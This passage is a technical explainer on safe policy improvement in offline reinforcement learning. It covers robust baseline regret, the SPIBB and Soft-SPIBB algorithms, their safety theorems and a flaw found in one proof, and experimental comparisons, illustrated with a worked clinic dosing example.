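Petrik and colleagues call this minimising robust baseline regret, where regret means the amount by which a policy falls short of the baseline.

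Suppose now the clinic knows that the current dose of tablets works 50% of the time and a higher dose works 60% of the time, but knows only that between 5% and 30% of stable patients relapse by the next visit. The higher dose scores between 5.93 and 7.88, and the current dose between 5.49 and 7.56. The standard test rejects the higher dose because its lowest score, 5.93, is below the current dose's highest, 7.56. But both scores rise or fall together with the relapse rate, and the higher dose scores at least 0.32 more at every relapse rate in that range.

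In a starker example from the paper, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at a step that the model describes exactly. Both policies then take the same action, which is worth either +10 or −10. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is +10, but the new policy is better by 1 whichever value is correct.

The baseline's difference from itself is zero in every model, so the policy that maximizes the new objective can't have a negative worst-case difference. If the true MDP is in the admissible set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline, and the safety guarantee holds with zeta equal to zero.

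Where the data can't show whether a change would help, this objective keeps the baseline's choice. In the original clinic, injections could be better or worse than tablets, so any change to the 1% share of injections would do harm in some admissible model, and the share stays at 1%. *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) shows the same contrast in control engineering, for a controller with a single adjustable gain. Worst-case design sets the gain close to zero, so the controller hardly acts, while the baseline-relative design leaves the gain unchanged.

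The best policy under this objective may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose two models are admissible. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and ties with it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by a coin flip guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

### An NP-hard problem and two shortcuts

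Petrik and colleagues proved that maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline is NP-hard. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard, because that model must make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. These requirements conflict where both policies use the same transition, so the planner can no longer find the worst case for each state-action pair separately.

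The problem becomes easy if the baseline's own transitions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same score in every admissible model, so maximising the difference is the same as maximising worst-case performance. The paper's approximate algorithm assumes these transitions are known. It sets e(s,a) to zero wherever a is the baseline's action, keeps the other error bars and solves the resulting robust MDP. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that the logs usually come from the baseline, so they contain plenty of data on its actions, and that errors in those transitions tend to affect both policies alike.

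However, this only makes sense if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, as the paper assumes. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the algorithm removes all the error bars and becomes plain optimisation in M-hat. The clinic's baseline occasionally prescribes injections, so the algorithm would treat their two-out-of-two success rate as exact and prescribe them to everyone.

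A simpler shortcut, the reward-adjusted MDP of Petrik and colleagues, keeps the probabilities in M-hat and subtracts a penalty from the reward for poorly understood actions:

adjusted reward(s,a) = r(s,a) − gamma × R_max / (1 − gamma) × e(s,a)

An ordinary planner can solve this model. If the true MDP is in the admissible set, a policy's score with the adjusted rewards is never higher than its true performance, so this score can replace the worst-case score in the standard safety test. But the penalty assumes that every error in the probabilities deprives the patient of the best possible future. In the clinic, the multiplier is 9, so each prescription of tablets carries a penalty of 2.25, although the maximum reward per visit is 1. Giving everyone tablets then scores 0.35, compared with 6.40 in the worst admissible model and 7.03 in reality.

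### The experiments of 2016 and 2019

The 2016 paper tested these methods on two simulated problems. The first was a grid of 36 states and four actions, modelled on customers using a website. Columns stood for stages of the interaction and rows for things like satisfaction, and in one of the three rows, attempts to move a customer along failed 90% of the time. The baseline was the best policy that ignores the rows. Each model used up to 3,000 observed transitions, and the results were averaged over 40 runs. With few observations, plain optimisation could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. The approximate algorithm improved on the baseline and clearly beat the other methods, including the reward-adjusted MDP, which was extremely conservative. The logs came from a policy choosing actions at random, so the algorithm did well even without the extra data on the baseline's actions that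 the paper assumes.

The second problem was buying and selling energy with a battery. It had 1,000 state-action pairs, but the physics of the battery is well understood, so the only uncertainty was how the price moved between 10 levels. The baseline was a policy computed with three price levels. Averaged over five runs, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases, while maximising worst-case performance did about as well as plain optimisation. The averages are encouraging, but 40 runs on the first problem and five on the second are too few to estimate reliably how often a method fails, which delta is supposed to control.

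The results were worse in the 2019 grid world experiment by Laroche and colleagues, which had 100,000 runs. The safety test failed every time for both the robust MDP and the reward-adjusted MDP, so the methods always returned the baseline. The robust MDP failed on every dataset under 50,000 trajectories, and changing delta made little difference. These failures follow from the formula for e(s,a). With 25 states, four actions and delta at 0.1, a state-action pair needs 13 observations before its error bar rules anything out, and some pairs in these logs had only one or two.

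With the safety test switched off, the robust MDP did worse than plain optimisation. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was plenty of data, and never went to the goal. The reward-adjusted MDP did better, but only after tuning. In theory the penalty should have been about 100/√N(s,a), but the value that worked was 0.003/√N(s,a), more than 30,000 times smaller. With a coefficient of 0.004 the policy avoided the goal, and with 0.002 it behaved like plain optimisation. Even with 0.003 it had catastrophic runs on small datasets. A penalty that small has no guarantee, and an organisation that can't try out policies has no way to find the right value.

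Laroche and colleagues left the approximate regret algorithm out of this comparison, partly because of how it treats random baselines. They also objected that it was too slow to run often enough to measure its failure rate, except on simple tasks, and that it needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee. That test also consistently failed in their experiments. So the 2019 results count against the standard test and the shortcuts but don't show that maximising the worst-case difference exactly would have failed, since nobody could compute it.

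### What the worst-case view still offers

Later work still compares both policies in the same model. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) admits any model that fits the logs nearly as well as the best-fitting one, instead of using error bars on individual pairs. This works for models that don't list states one by one, such as neural networks. The same safety proof applies if the margin for "nearly as well" is wide enough to include the true model. A user who isn't sure can choose a wider margin, but the improvements will be smaller.

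The guarantee also covers a baseline that didn't produce the logs. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1. The logs contain only moves to the left, but the baseline always goes right. A typical offline method would go left because the data support only that. But in some of the models that fit the logs, the right end gives the higher reward, so a policy that goes left does worse than the baseline. Only going right, as the baseline does, avoids that risk. The proof applies to an exact solution, whereas the paper's neural network program solves the problem approximately. Jiang and Xie also mention that optimising a difference can be numerically more stable than optimising an absolute score.

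Error bars can also allow for problems that more data won't fix. Suppose the clinic's doctors gave injections to patients who looked healthier, but didn't record how healthy they looked. Injections would then seem better than they are, no matter how much data the clinic logged. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies this problem for single decisions, using a set of models that reflects how strongly an unrecorded factor might have influenced treatment. If the resulting range for a treatment's effect on some type of patient includes zero, the policy with the best worst-case difference from the baseline keeps the baseline's choice for that type.

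## Keeping the baseline's choices where data are scarce

Maximising the worst-case difference from the baseline is NP-hard, so Laroche and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule. Their algorithm, SPIBB, copies the baseline's choices where data are scarce and optimises the rest as if M-hat were correct. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that the admissible set appears only in the theory behind the guarantee. SPIBB doesn't construct the set or search for a worst model.

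(The "bootstrapping" in the name means leaning on the baseline. It has nothing to do with the bootstrap that resamples data to get a confidence bound.)

The algorithm dates from 2019. Engelen and colleagues call it one of the most commonly used methods for safe policy improvement, and their 2025 method extends it.

### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the logs, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N_min. It takes six steps:

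1. Build M-hat from the logs and record the count N(s,a) for every state-action pair.
2. Freeze every pair whose count is below N_min. The new policy must take a frozen action exactly as often as the baseline does.
3. Start with the baseline as the current policy.
4. Evaluate the current policy in M-hat. This gives a value Q(s,a) for each pair, the expected score from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
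5. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the unfrozen actions and give the whole sum to the unfrozen action with the highest Q(s,a). The other unfrozen actions get zero.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Without the freezing, this is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. Freezing adds almost no running time, which made it practical for Laroche and colleagues to run their main comparison 100,000 times, using 100 processors for a day.

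The repetition in step 6 matters because an action's value depends on what the policy does later. An action that leads to a state where the policy acts badly has a low value in the first round. If step 5 improves the policy in that state, the action's value rises in the second round, and the action may become the best choice.

### One state with four actions

Suppose N_min is 10 and the logs give these figures for one state:

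| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | Plain optimisation | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Actions 2 and 4 have counts below 10, so they keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The remaining 0.6, which actions 1 and 3 shared, all goes to action 3 because it has the higher estimate of the two. Plain optimisation would always take action 2, based on four observations.

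If the other three estimates are right but action 2 is actually worth nothing, the average decision in this state is worth 0.85 under the baseline, 1.25 under SPIBB and zero under plain optimisation. SPIBB gains 0.4 by moving a probability of 0.4 from an action worth 1 to an action worth 2. This gain doesn't depend on what actions 2 and 4 are worth, because SPIBB takes each of them as often as the baseline does.

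This caution can mean a smaller improvement. If action 2 really is worth 3, always taking it would gain 1.25 over the baseline, while SPIBB gains only 0.4. SPIBB also keeps taking action 4 one time in ten, although that action looks like the worst of the four.

Another way to be cautious is to avoid rarely tried actions. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) includes one such method, R-MIN, which gives the worst possible value to every pair with a low count. In the example, R-MIN would always take action 3. But if action 2 is really worth 6, R-MIN scores 2 in this state, compared with 2.65 for the baseline and 3.05 for SPIBB. Avoiding an uncertain action also changes the baseline, and this can do harm if much of the baseline's performance came from that action.

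The counts in this example are more lopsided than real ones would be. An action that the baseline takes 30% of the time should appear about 26 times in 86 visits, not four. In a state with many visits, the frozen actions are usually ones that the baseline seldom takes, so SPIBB can redistribute most of the probability. In a state with fewer than N_min visits, every action is frozen and SPIBB follows the baseline.

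### What the threshold does in the clinic

The clinic's logs show 198 prescriptions of tablets and two of injections. With N_min at 10, injections are frozen at 1%. Tablets are the only unfrozen action for relapsed patients, so they keep their 99%. SPIBB therefore returns the baseline, which avoids the mistake of giving everyone injections but doesn't improve on it.

SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if the logs contain enough samples of at least two actions there. It therefore can't improve a baseline that always takes the same action in each state, because the logs contain no data on the alternatives. Scholl and colleagues had this problem with a baseline they wrote by hand for one of their tests, and they had to mix in some random actions.

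When N_min is zero, SPIBB freezes nothing and becomes plain optimisation, while a very high N_min freezes everything, so SPIBB returns the baseline.

Between these extremes, a higher threshold makes a wrong switch less likely but takes longer to reach. The clinic sees 200 relapses a year and gives injections to 1% of them, so it needs five years to record ten injections. With a threshold of ten and the tablets' success rate estimated at 0.5, SPIBB would then switch everyone to injections if six or more of those ten patients recovered. Since injections really work 30% of the time, the chance of this wrong switch is about 5%. With a threshold of 30, the chance falls to about 0.6%, but the clinic has to wait 15 years.

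The example also shows that the rule is crude, because once a pair reaches the threshold, SPIBB treats the pair's estimate as exact, whether it comes from ten observations or 10,000.

### The two theorems

In the first of two theorems about the algorithm, Laroche and colleagues proved that the loop converges to the policy that performs best in M-hat among all policies that copy the baseline at the frozen pairs.

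The second theorem is the safety guarantee. With probability at least 1 − delta, the new policy performs no worse in the real environment than the baseline minus zeta, where

zeta = 4 × V_max / (1 − gamma) × √( (2 / N_min) × ln( 2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / delta ) ) − G

V_max, which is 10 in the clinic, is an upper limit on the absolute value of the return. G is the predicted gain, which is the new policy's performance in M-hat minus the baseline's. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem in the same form, with the logarithm inside the square root.

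The first term allows for errors in M-hat, and it shrinks as N_min grows. G can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose. If G is larger than the first term, zeta is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. In practice the first term is usually very large. For the clinic, with N_min at 10 and delta at 0.05, it is about 469 on a scale that ends at 10.

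The new theorem extends an earlier one by Petrik and colleagues, in which a single rarely tried action anywhere is enough to make the bound useless. In all the experiments by Laroche and colleagues, the largest error bar in the model was at its maximum of 2, so the older theorem guaranteed nothing. In the new theorem, the user chooses N_min, and state-action pairs that appear in the data fewer than N_min times don't affect the first term of the bound.

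The bound also copes better with long horizons than importance sampling does. Laroche and colleagues treat 1/(1 − gamma) as the effective number of steps that matter. For a fixed V_max, the first term grows in proportion to that number, whereas the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the horizon. (If longer horizons also mean larger returns, V_max grows too, and the first term can grow with the square of the horizon.)

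### How the proof deals with rarely tried actions

The proof has to account for SPIBB's continued use of the bad estimates in M-hat. SPIBB can't increase the probability of a frozen action, but it scores each unfrozen action by estimating what follows, which may include frozen actions at later visits. In the clinic, part of the estimated score for prescribing tablets comes from the chance of a later injection, which always cures the patient in M-hat.

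In the clinic, the estimated recovery rate for injections is off by 0.7, but this barely changes the baseline's score (7.05 in M-hat, 7.02 in reality) because only one relapse in 100 leads to an injection. For the policy of always injecting, the gap between the two scores is more than two points. The bad estimate therefore does serious damage only when the planner is free to choose injections much more often than the baseline does.

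The appendix to the paper proves this intuition. It first rewrites the problem so that the frozen actions are no longer choices, using options, the multi-step routines that Guo and colleagues proposed for shortening horizons. Each unfrozen action a has its own option, which takes a, moves to the next state and draws an action from the baseline. If that action is frozen, the option takes it, moves to the next state and draws again. If it is unfrozen, the option ends there without taking it, and the policy chooses a new option.

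In the clinic, the option that starts with tablets usually lasts one visit. But half of the patients who take tablets are still in relapse at the next visit, and one relapse in 100 leads to an injection. So after about one tablet prescription in 200, the option includes an injection before the policy's next choice.

Every policy that copies the baseline at the frozen pairs is equivalent to some way of choosing among these options, and vice versa, so the rewritten problem has no constraint. It is a semi-Markov decision process, which is like an MDP except that one choice can last several steps. Earlier work had shown that policy iteration converges in such processes, which proves the first theorem.

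The safety theorem requires an error bound for each option, and the proof uses the fact that SPIBB changes the policy only at unfrozen pairs, which have at least N_min examples in the logs. Every option starts with one of these pairs. If the baseline produced the logs, each example also shows what happened next, with frozen actions occurring as often as the baseline takes them. The logs then contain at least N_min trial runs of every option, from its first action to the policy's next choice. The proof requires only the average result of the whole option, so the estimates for individual frozen actions don't have to be accurate.

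The options then satisfy the same kind of concentration inequality that Petrik and colleagues used. With probability at least 1 − delta, every option's estimated discounted outcomes are within an L1 distance of e from the true ones, where e is the square root in the formula for zeta. If the policy could also choose freely at pairs with one or two observations, e would exceed 2, the largest possible distance, and the bound would be useless.

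The next step converts these errors into an error in a policy's total score. For each option, M-hat can be wrong about the reward collected along the way and about where the option ends. Each of these errors can change the score by at most e × V_max. Adding them up over all future choices, with discounting, gives

| performance in the real environment − performance in M-hat | ≤ 2 × e × V_max / (1 − gamma)

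This holds for every policy that copies the baseline at the frozen pairs, and so for both the new policy and the baseline itself. In the worst case, M-hat overrates the new policy by this amount and underrates the baseline by the same amount. The real gain is therefore at least

G − 4 × e × V_max / (1 − gamma)

which is the theorem.

One step of the proof is less complete than the rest. The trial runs in the logs are a fair sample of what each option leads to, but SPIBB plans with M-hat, which builds its prediction from separate estimates for each pair, including the frozen ones. The appendix treats the sample and the prediction as the same. They should be close when there is plenty of data, but they can differ, most obviously when the baseline sometimes takes an action that isn't in the logs. Engelen and colleagues set all the transition probabilities for such an action to zero, which in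 effect disables it in M-hat, but the new policy will still take it as often as the baseline does.

The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the 2 in the error bound is unnecessary but couldn't prove it. The last step loosens the bound further by assuming that M-hat's errors on the two policies go in opposite directions, even though the policies share every frozen action. The standard safety test for robust planning has the same weakness. If SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged, as it does in the clinic, the actual loss is zero, but the theorem still allows a loss of 469.

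### Judging safety by the worst runs

Because the theorem is so loose, the case for SPIBB depends largely on experiments. The average score is a poor test of safety because a method can do well on average and still sometimes produce a terrible policy. Laroche and colleagues therefore also report conditional value at risk (CVaR). The 1% CVaR is the average performance of the worst 1% of runs, such as the worst 1,000 out of 100,000.

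Suppose a baseline scores 0.4, and a new method scores 0.55 in 99,500 of 100,000 runs and zero in the other 500. The new method's mean is 0.547, well above the baseline. It does worse than the baseline in only 0.5% of runs, so it would meet the guarantee at delta = 0.05. But its 1% CVaR, the mean of its worst 1,000 runs, is only 0.275 because half of those runs score zero.

CVaR thus measures how bad the failures are, whereas delta only limits how common they are. The two are related, because if the 1% CVaR is at least as high as the baseline's score, fewer than 1% of the runs scored below the baseline.

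CVaR describes the worst datasets, not the worst-treated patients, because each run's score is an average over all patients. It also takes many runs to estimate, because the 1% CVaR from 1,000 runs is an average of only ten scores. It can be calculated only in simulation, because an organisation with one set of logs can't see how the method would have done on others.

### The gridworld comparison

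The main comparison in 2019 used the five-by-five grid on which plain optimisation had its catastrophic runs. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. When it tries to move up, down, left or right, it goes the intended way 75% of the time, the opposite way 5% and to each side 10%. With gamma at 0.95, the best possible policy scores 0.6, about what an agent would get for arriving in ten moves. The baseline is a fixed random policy that scores 0.4, which corresponds to about 18 moves.

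In each of the 100,000 runs, the researchers tried every method on datasets of between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

SPIBB was safe almost everywhere on the 1% CVaR measure, except that with a low threshold N_min and only 10 trajectories, its worst runs fell slightly below the baseline. Raising N_min made SPIBB more conservative. At N_min = 20 it was safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets. The reward-adjusted MDP had one of the two best averages at the only penalty that worked, with SPIBB not far behind. SPIBB was much less sensitive to N_min than the reward-adjusted MDP was to its penalty, and it avoided the catastrophic runs that the reward-adjusted MDP had on small datasets.

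A looser version of SPIBB had the other top average. It may take a frozen action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It has no safety guarantee, but its worst runs were better than those of the original SPIBB.

The comparison with the held-out test of Thomas and colleagues needs more care. Laroche and colleagues tried values of delta from 0.1 to 1 and reported the one that worked best, 0.9. That value accepts a 90% chance that the true performance is below the "lower bound", so it is hardly a confidence requirement. The t-test formula in the paper's appendix puts this bound above the sample average, by about 1.28 standard errors in a large sample. Their version also tested a range of mixtures of the new policy and the baseline on the same held-out data and returned the one with the highest bound, whereas Thomas and colleagues test a single candidate.

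In this form, the held-out test was nearly safe but fell well short of the optimum. It was more cautious than plain optimisation on small datasets and did slightly better on large ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SPIBB makes better use of the same logs. It provides little evidence of how reliable the held-out test is at a stricter setting such as delta = 0.05, where the test would be more likely to keep the baseline.

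For every method, the researchers could see the true performance at each setting before choosing which results to feature. An organisation would have to choose N_min without this information.

### Weak and strong baselines

A single grid may favor one method by chance, so the second experiment generated a new random environment for every run. Each had 50 states (25 according to an appendix) and four actions, and each action could lead to any of four next states. The only reward was for reaching a final state, which the researchers chose to be as hard to reach as possible.

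They also varied the quality of the baseline, from 10% to 90% of the way from choosing actions at random to playing optimally. To compare different environments, they rescaled the scores so that the baseline scored 0 and the optimal policy scored 1.

With the weakest baseline, plain optimisation and the reward-adjusted MDP performed better on average than SPIBB and were also safer. Almost any reasonable use of the data improves on a policy that is close to random, so copying that policy wherever data are scarce mostly preserves its mistakes. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

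With the strongest baseline, most changes do harm, and SPIBB's caution helped. The averages were fairly close. The looser version of SPIBB had the highest, followed by the reward-adjusted MDP, the original SPIBB and plain optimisation. In the worst 1% of runs, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe by the researchers' standard.

Laroche and colleagues consider a rescaled score of −0.5 still good and say that the theory predicts a loss of this kind. A score of −0.5 means that performance fell below the baseline by half the distance between the baseline and the optimum. For a baseline already 90% of the way to the optimum, this is a modest fall, from 90% to 85%. But "predicts" is too strong, because at the thresholds used in these experiments the theorem permits a loss of any size. The good results therefore come from how the algorithm behaves in practice, not from the theorem's guarantee.

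These results suggest that SPIBB is most useful to an organisation whose current policy is already good. Such policies are common in medicine and industrial control, but users can't always be sure that theirs is one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism that SPIBB relies on the baseline being safe. If the baseline occasionally does something dangerous and the logs contain only a few examples, SPIBB will keep doing it at the same rate.

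The way the researchers built the baselines may also have helped SPIBB. They favoured actions with higher true values under the optimal policy, then added random errors, so the resulting baseline tends to take good actions often and bad actions rarely. Where data are scarce, copying such a policy is likely to work better than copying one whose designers had to guess which actions were good.

### Later tests

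Scholl and colleagues dealt with this objection in 2022. They repeated the random-environment test, but after building a strong baseline they added a second rewarding final state that it was not built for. They also used a benchmark called Wet Chicken, in which someone paddles a small boat on a river above a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but going over sends it back to the start. There are 25 positions and five actions. They wrote the baseline by hand, without using the optimal policy. It heads for the middle of the river and paddles back from there, with 10% random actions mixed in. It scores 29.8, against 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

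They ran each method 10,000 times on both benchmarks, after searching for its best settings. For SPIBB, the best threshold was 10 in the random environments and 7 on the river.

The results support the main idea behind SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues divide the methods into those that limit how far the policy can move from the baseline, such as SPIBB, and those that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as the reward-adjusted MDP and R-MIN. The value-lowering methods had the best average performance, especially with a lot of data. The policy-limiting methods generally had the better 1% CVaR, particularly with little data. In the random environments, a value-lowering method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from each action's value overtook them when the datasets were large. It did poorly on the river, apparently because it couldn't estimate those errors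 well.

Wienhöft and colleagues compared SPIBB with plain optimisation again in 2023, using the original gridworld, the river and a resource-gathering problem with 376 states. In all three, the worst runs of plain optimisation fell well below the baseline at several dataset sizes, and SPIBB was more reliable. Their 1% CVaR is a rougher estimate than the one from 2019 because they used fewer runs, 1,000 for each dataset size. They too treated N_min as a setting to tune, because the theorem gives a useful guarantee only at thresholds far too high for any realistic dataset.

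In the 2022 results, the original SPIBB and its looser version did worst among the policy-limiting methods on both benchmarks. The original strictly freezes the baseline's choices at rarely tried pairs, while the methods that beat both versions allow small changes there, with tighter limits where there are fewer observations.

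## Choosing a hard, soft or selective fallback

SPIBB's only precaution is to make the new policy copy the baseline exactly below the threshold. Several later methods loosen this rule. They differ in which changes they allow, how much they improve the policy and whether they have a valid safety proof.

### Letting rare actions become rarer

Relaxed SPIBB, the looser version from the 2019 tests, may take a frozen action less often than the baseline does, but never more often.

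In the four-action example, with estimated values of 1, 3, 2 and 0.5 and actions 2 and 4 frozen, SPIBB returned probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Relaxed SPIBB returns 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Action 2 stays at 0.3, the most the rule allows, and the 0.1 on action 4 moves to action 3.

Relaxed SPIBB can drop an action that appears only twice in the logs and went badly both times. This helps when the baseline occasionally does something harmful.

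However, two bad results may be bad luck. If action 4 is really worth 10, the average decision in this state is worth 2.7 under the baseline and 3.1 under SPIBB, but only 2.3 under relaxed SPIBB.

Relaxed SPIBB has no safety theorem, because SPIBB's proof relies on the trial runs in the logs, and a policy that drops action 4 no longer matches them. Scholl and colleagues call Relaxed SPIBB a heuristic, although it did better than the original in most of the 2019 tests.

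### A budget for changes

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change to the policy in a state s as long as

sum over actions a of e(s,a) × | new probability of a − baseline probability of a | ≤ epsilon

Here e(s,a) is an error bar on the estimated value of an action, as a fraction of the largest possible return:

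e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) × ln( 2 × |S| × |A| / delta ) )

If the estimate of an action's value is off by up to e and the policy moves probability x onto that action, the resulting loss can be as large as e × x. The budget epsilon therefore limits the loss from estimation errors at each decision. A small change in the probability of a poorly estimated action can use as much of the budget as a large change for a well estimated one.

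SPIBB is a special case of Soft-SPIBB. Setting e to infinity for frozen state-action pairs forbids any change to their probabilities. Setting e to epsilon/2 for all other pairs allows any change to theirs, because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities can't add up to more than 2.

Like SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB alternates between evaluating the current policy in M-hat and improving it. Nadjahi and colleagues offer two ways to do the improvement step. The exact algorithm solves a linear program in each state, which finds the best policy within the budget. The approximate algorithm is greedy:

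1. Start from the baseline's probabilities and the full budget.
2. Take probability away from the action with the lowest estimated value.
3. Give it to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of its own error bar.
4. Subtract the cost from the budget, then repeat with the next-worst action until the budget runs out or no better action remains.

In the four-action example, let e be 1/√N(s,a), which gives error bars of 0.14, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.71, and let epsilon be 0.25. Action 4 has the lowest value, so it loses its probability of 0.1. That probability moves to action 3, whose gain of 1.5 and error bar of 0.18 give a better ratio than action 2's gain of 2.5 and error bar of 0.50. This uses 0.1 × (0.71 + 0.18), or 0.09, of epsilon. Next, action 1's probability of 0.4 moves to action 3, which uses another 0.13. The remaining 0.03 allows a probability of about 0.03 to move from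 action 3 to action 2.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Average value if the estimates are right | Average value if action 2 is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.15 | 1.25 |
| Relaxed SPIBB | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| Soft-SPIBB, approximate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.34 |
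| Soft-SPIBB, exact | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.53 | 0.46 |

The exact algorithm uses the whole budget to move 0.39 of the probability from action 1 to action 2, because that move adds slightly more estimated value per unit of budget than any other. It gets the best result if the estimates are right and falls below the baseline if action 2 is worthless. The trade-off was milder in the 2019 experiments, where the exact algorithm did slightly better on average than the approximate one but was slightly less safe. The approximate algorithm was also much faster. In a speed test, it was faster even than SPIBB and took about twice as long as plain optimisation.

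Those experiments used 100,000 random environments of the kind Laroche and colleagues had used to test SPIBB. With the strongest baseline, the approximate algorithm clearly beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was this strong and the logs held fewer than 20 trajectories. It was also fairly easy to tune, since its results changed gradually with epsilon.

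### What was wrong with the safety proof

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, and other researchers repeated the claim. Scholl's 2021 master's thesis, *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, showed that the proof fails. Scholl and colleagues published a shorter version of the argument in 2022.

The proof has to limit the error in a policy's value when it is estimated from M-hat. An action's estimated value contains an error from the next transition, plus gamma times the error from the transition after that, and so on. To bound this total, Nadjahi and colleagues assumed that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next. For every state-action pair, the average error bar at the next step under the baseline is at most kappa times the current error bar, where kappa is a constant below 1/gamma. Each later step then adds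 less to the total than the one before.

Scholl and colleagues found a simple process that breaks this assumption. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n is 2 and the logs contain 200 visits to the starting state, each final state has about 100 visits. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so the final states' error bars are about √2, or 1.41, times as long as the starting state's. With gamma at 0.9, the assumption requires this ratio to be less than 1.11.

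More data doesn't help, because the counts all grow in proportion and the ratio stays the same. For n final states, the average ratio is at least √n however the visits divide among them, so for any gamma, a large enough n breaks the assumption.

The assumption also fails outside contrived examples. It fails in the clinic if the logs include about 1,000 visits by stable patients. For those visits, the average error bar at the next step is 1.14 times the current one, mainly because some patients relapse and the clinic has less data on relapses. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments from the 2019 experiments, which used a gamma of 0.95. They found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held at every pair when gamma was above 0.6.

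Nadjahi and colleagues' second theorem doesn't use this assumption. It requires the new policy to be "advantageous", meaning that in every state its choices are at least as good on average as the baseline's if the baseline makes all later decisions. One round of Soft-SPIBB ensures this in M-hat, but further rounds don't, because each compares choices using the values of the previous round's policy instead of the baseline's.

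Even the one-round version turned out to lack a guarantee. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which covers averages of independent observations, to the action values computed in M-hat. Each of those values combines estimated transitions from across the model, so it isn't such an average.

### The repaired version

Scholl's correction replaces the values from M-hat with averages from the logs. For each state-action pair, it averages the returns that patients earned after that action. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to these averages, provided that the returns are independent. If the patient histories are separate, using one return per patient for each pair is enough. In one continuous log, the returns overlap, and spacing them out makes them only approximately independent.

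The new algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, works like the approximate algorithm but keeps a second running total. This total is the new policy's advantage over the baseline, estimated from the logged returns. The algorithm rejects any shift of probability that would make it negative.

The corrected proof is short. The true difference in performance between the two policies is a discounted sum over all the states that the new policy visits. At each one, the term to add is the change in each action's probability times that action's true value under the baseline. Replacing the true values with the logged averages gives a sum that the second balance keeps at zero or above. The error from this replacement is at most epsilon × G_max per visit, where G_max is the largest absolute value of the return, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − gamma). With probability at least 1 − delta, the loss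 is therefore at most

zeta = epsilon × G_max / (1 − gamma)

The user can fix this loss before seeing any data. More data then leaves zeta unchanged but shortens the error bars, so the same budget allows larger changes. Returns in the clinic range from 0 to 10, and subtracting a constant from the rewards centres the returns on zero, so G_max is 5. Keeping zeta at 0.2 then requires an epsilon of 0.004. At delta = 0.05, the clinic could raise the share of injections from 1% to about 1.16%.

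Scholl and colleagues also propose Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, a version without a theorem that borrows the idea of relaxed SPIBB. Only increases in an action's probability count against the budget. In the four-action example, with half the earlier budget because only one side of each move now counts, it returns probabilities of 0, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.

### The 2022 comparison

When Scholl and colleagues compared methods on the random environments and the Wet Chicken river, all three soft algorithms beat SPIBB and relaxed SPIBB. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the best on both benchmarks, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The original Soft-SPIBB came next, with the repaired version close behind it, so restoring the theorem reduced performance only slightly.

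Chance is unlikely to explain these differences in the random environments. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy 1, Scholl's thesis reports standard errors below 0.001 for the averages and between 0.003 and 0.006 for the 1% CVaR. The river results are noisier. The optimal policy beats the baseline by about 13 points there, and the standard error of the 1% CVaR was mostly below 0.2 points for the SPIBB family but as high as 0.7 for some other methods.

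The thesis also tested a version of Soft-SPIBB that stops after one round. In the random environments, it was the only method whose worst 1% of runs never beat the baseline at any dataset size. Stopping after one round therefore gives up much of the improvement without making the policy safer in practice.

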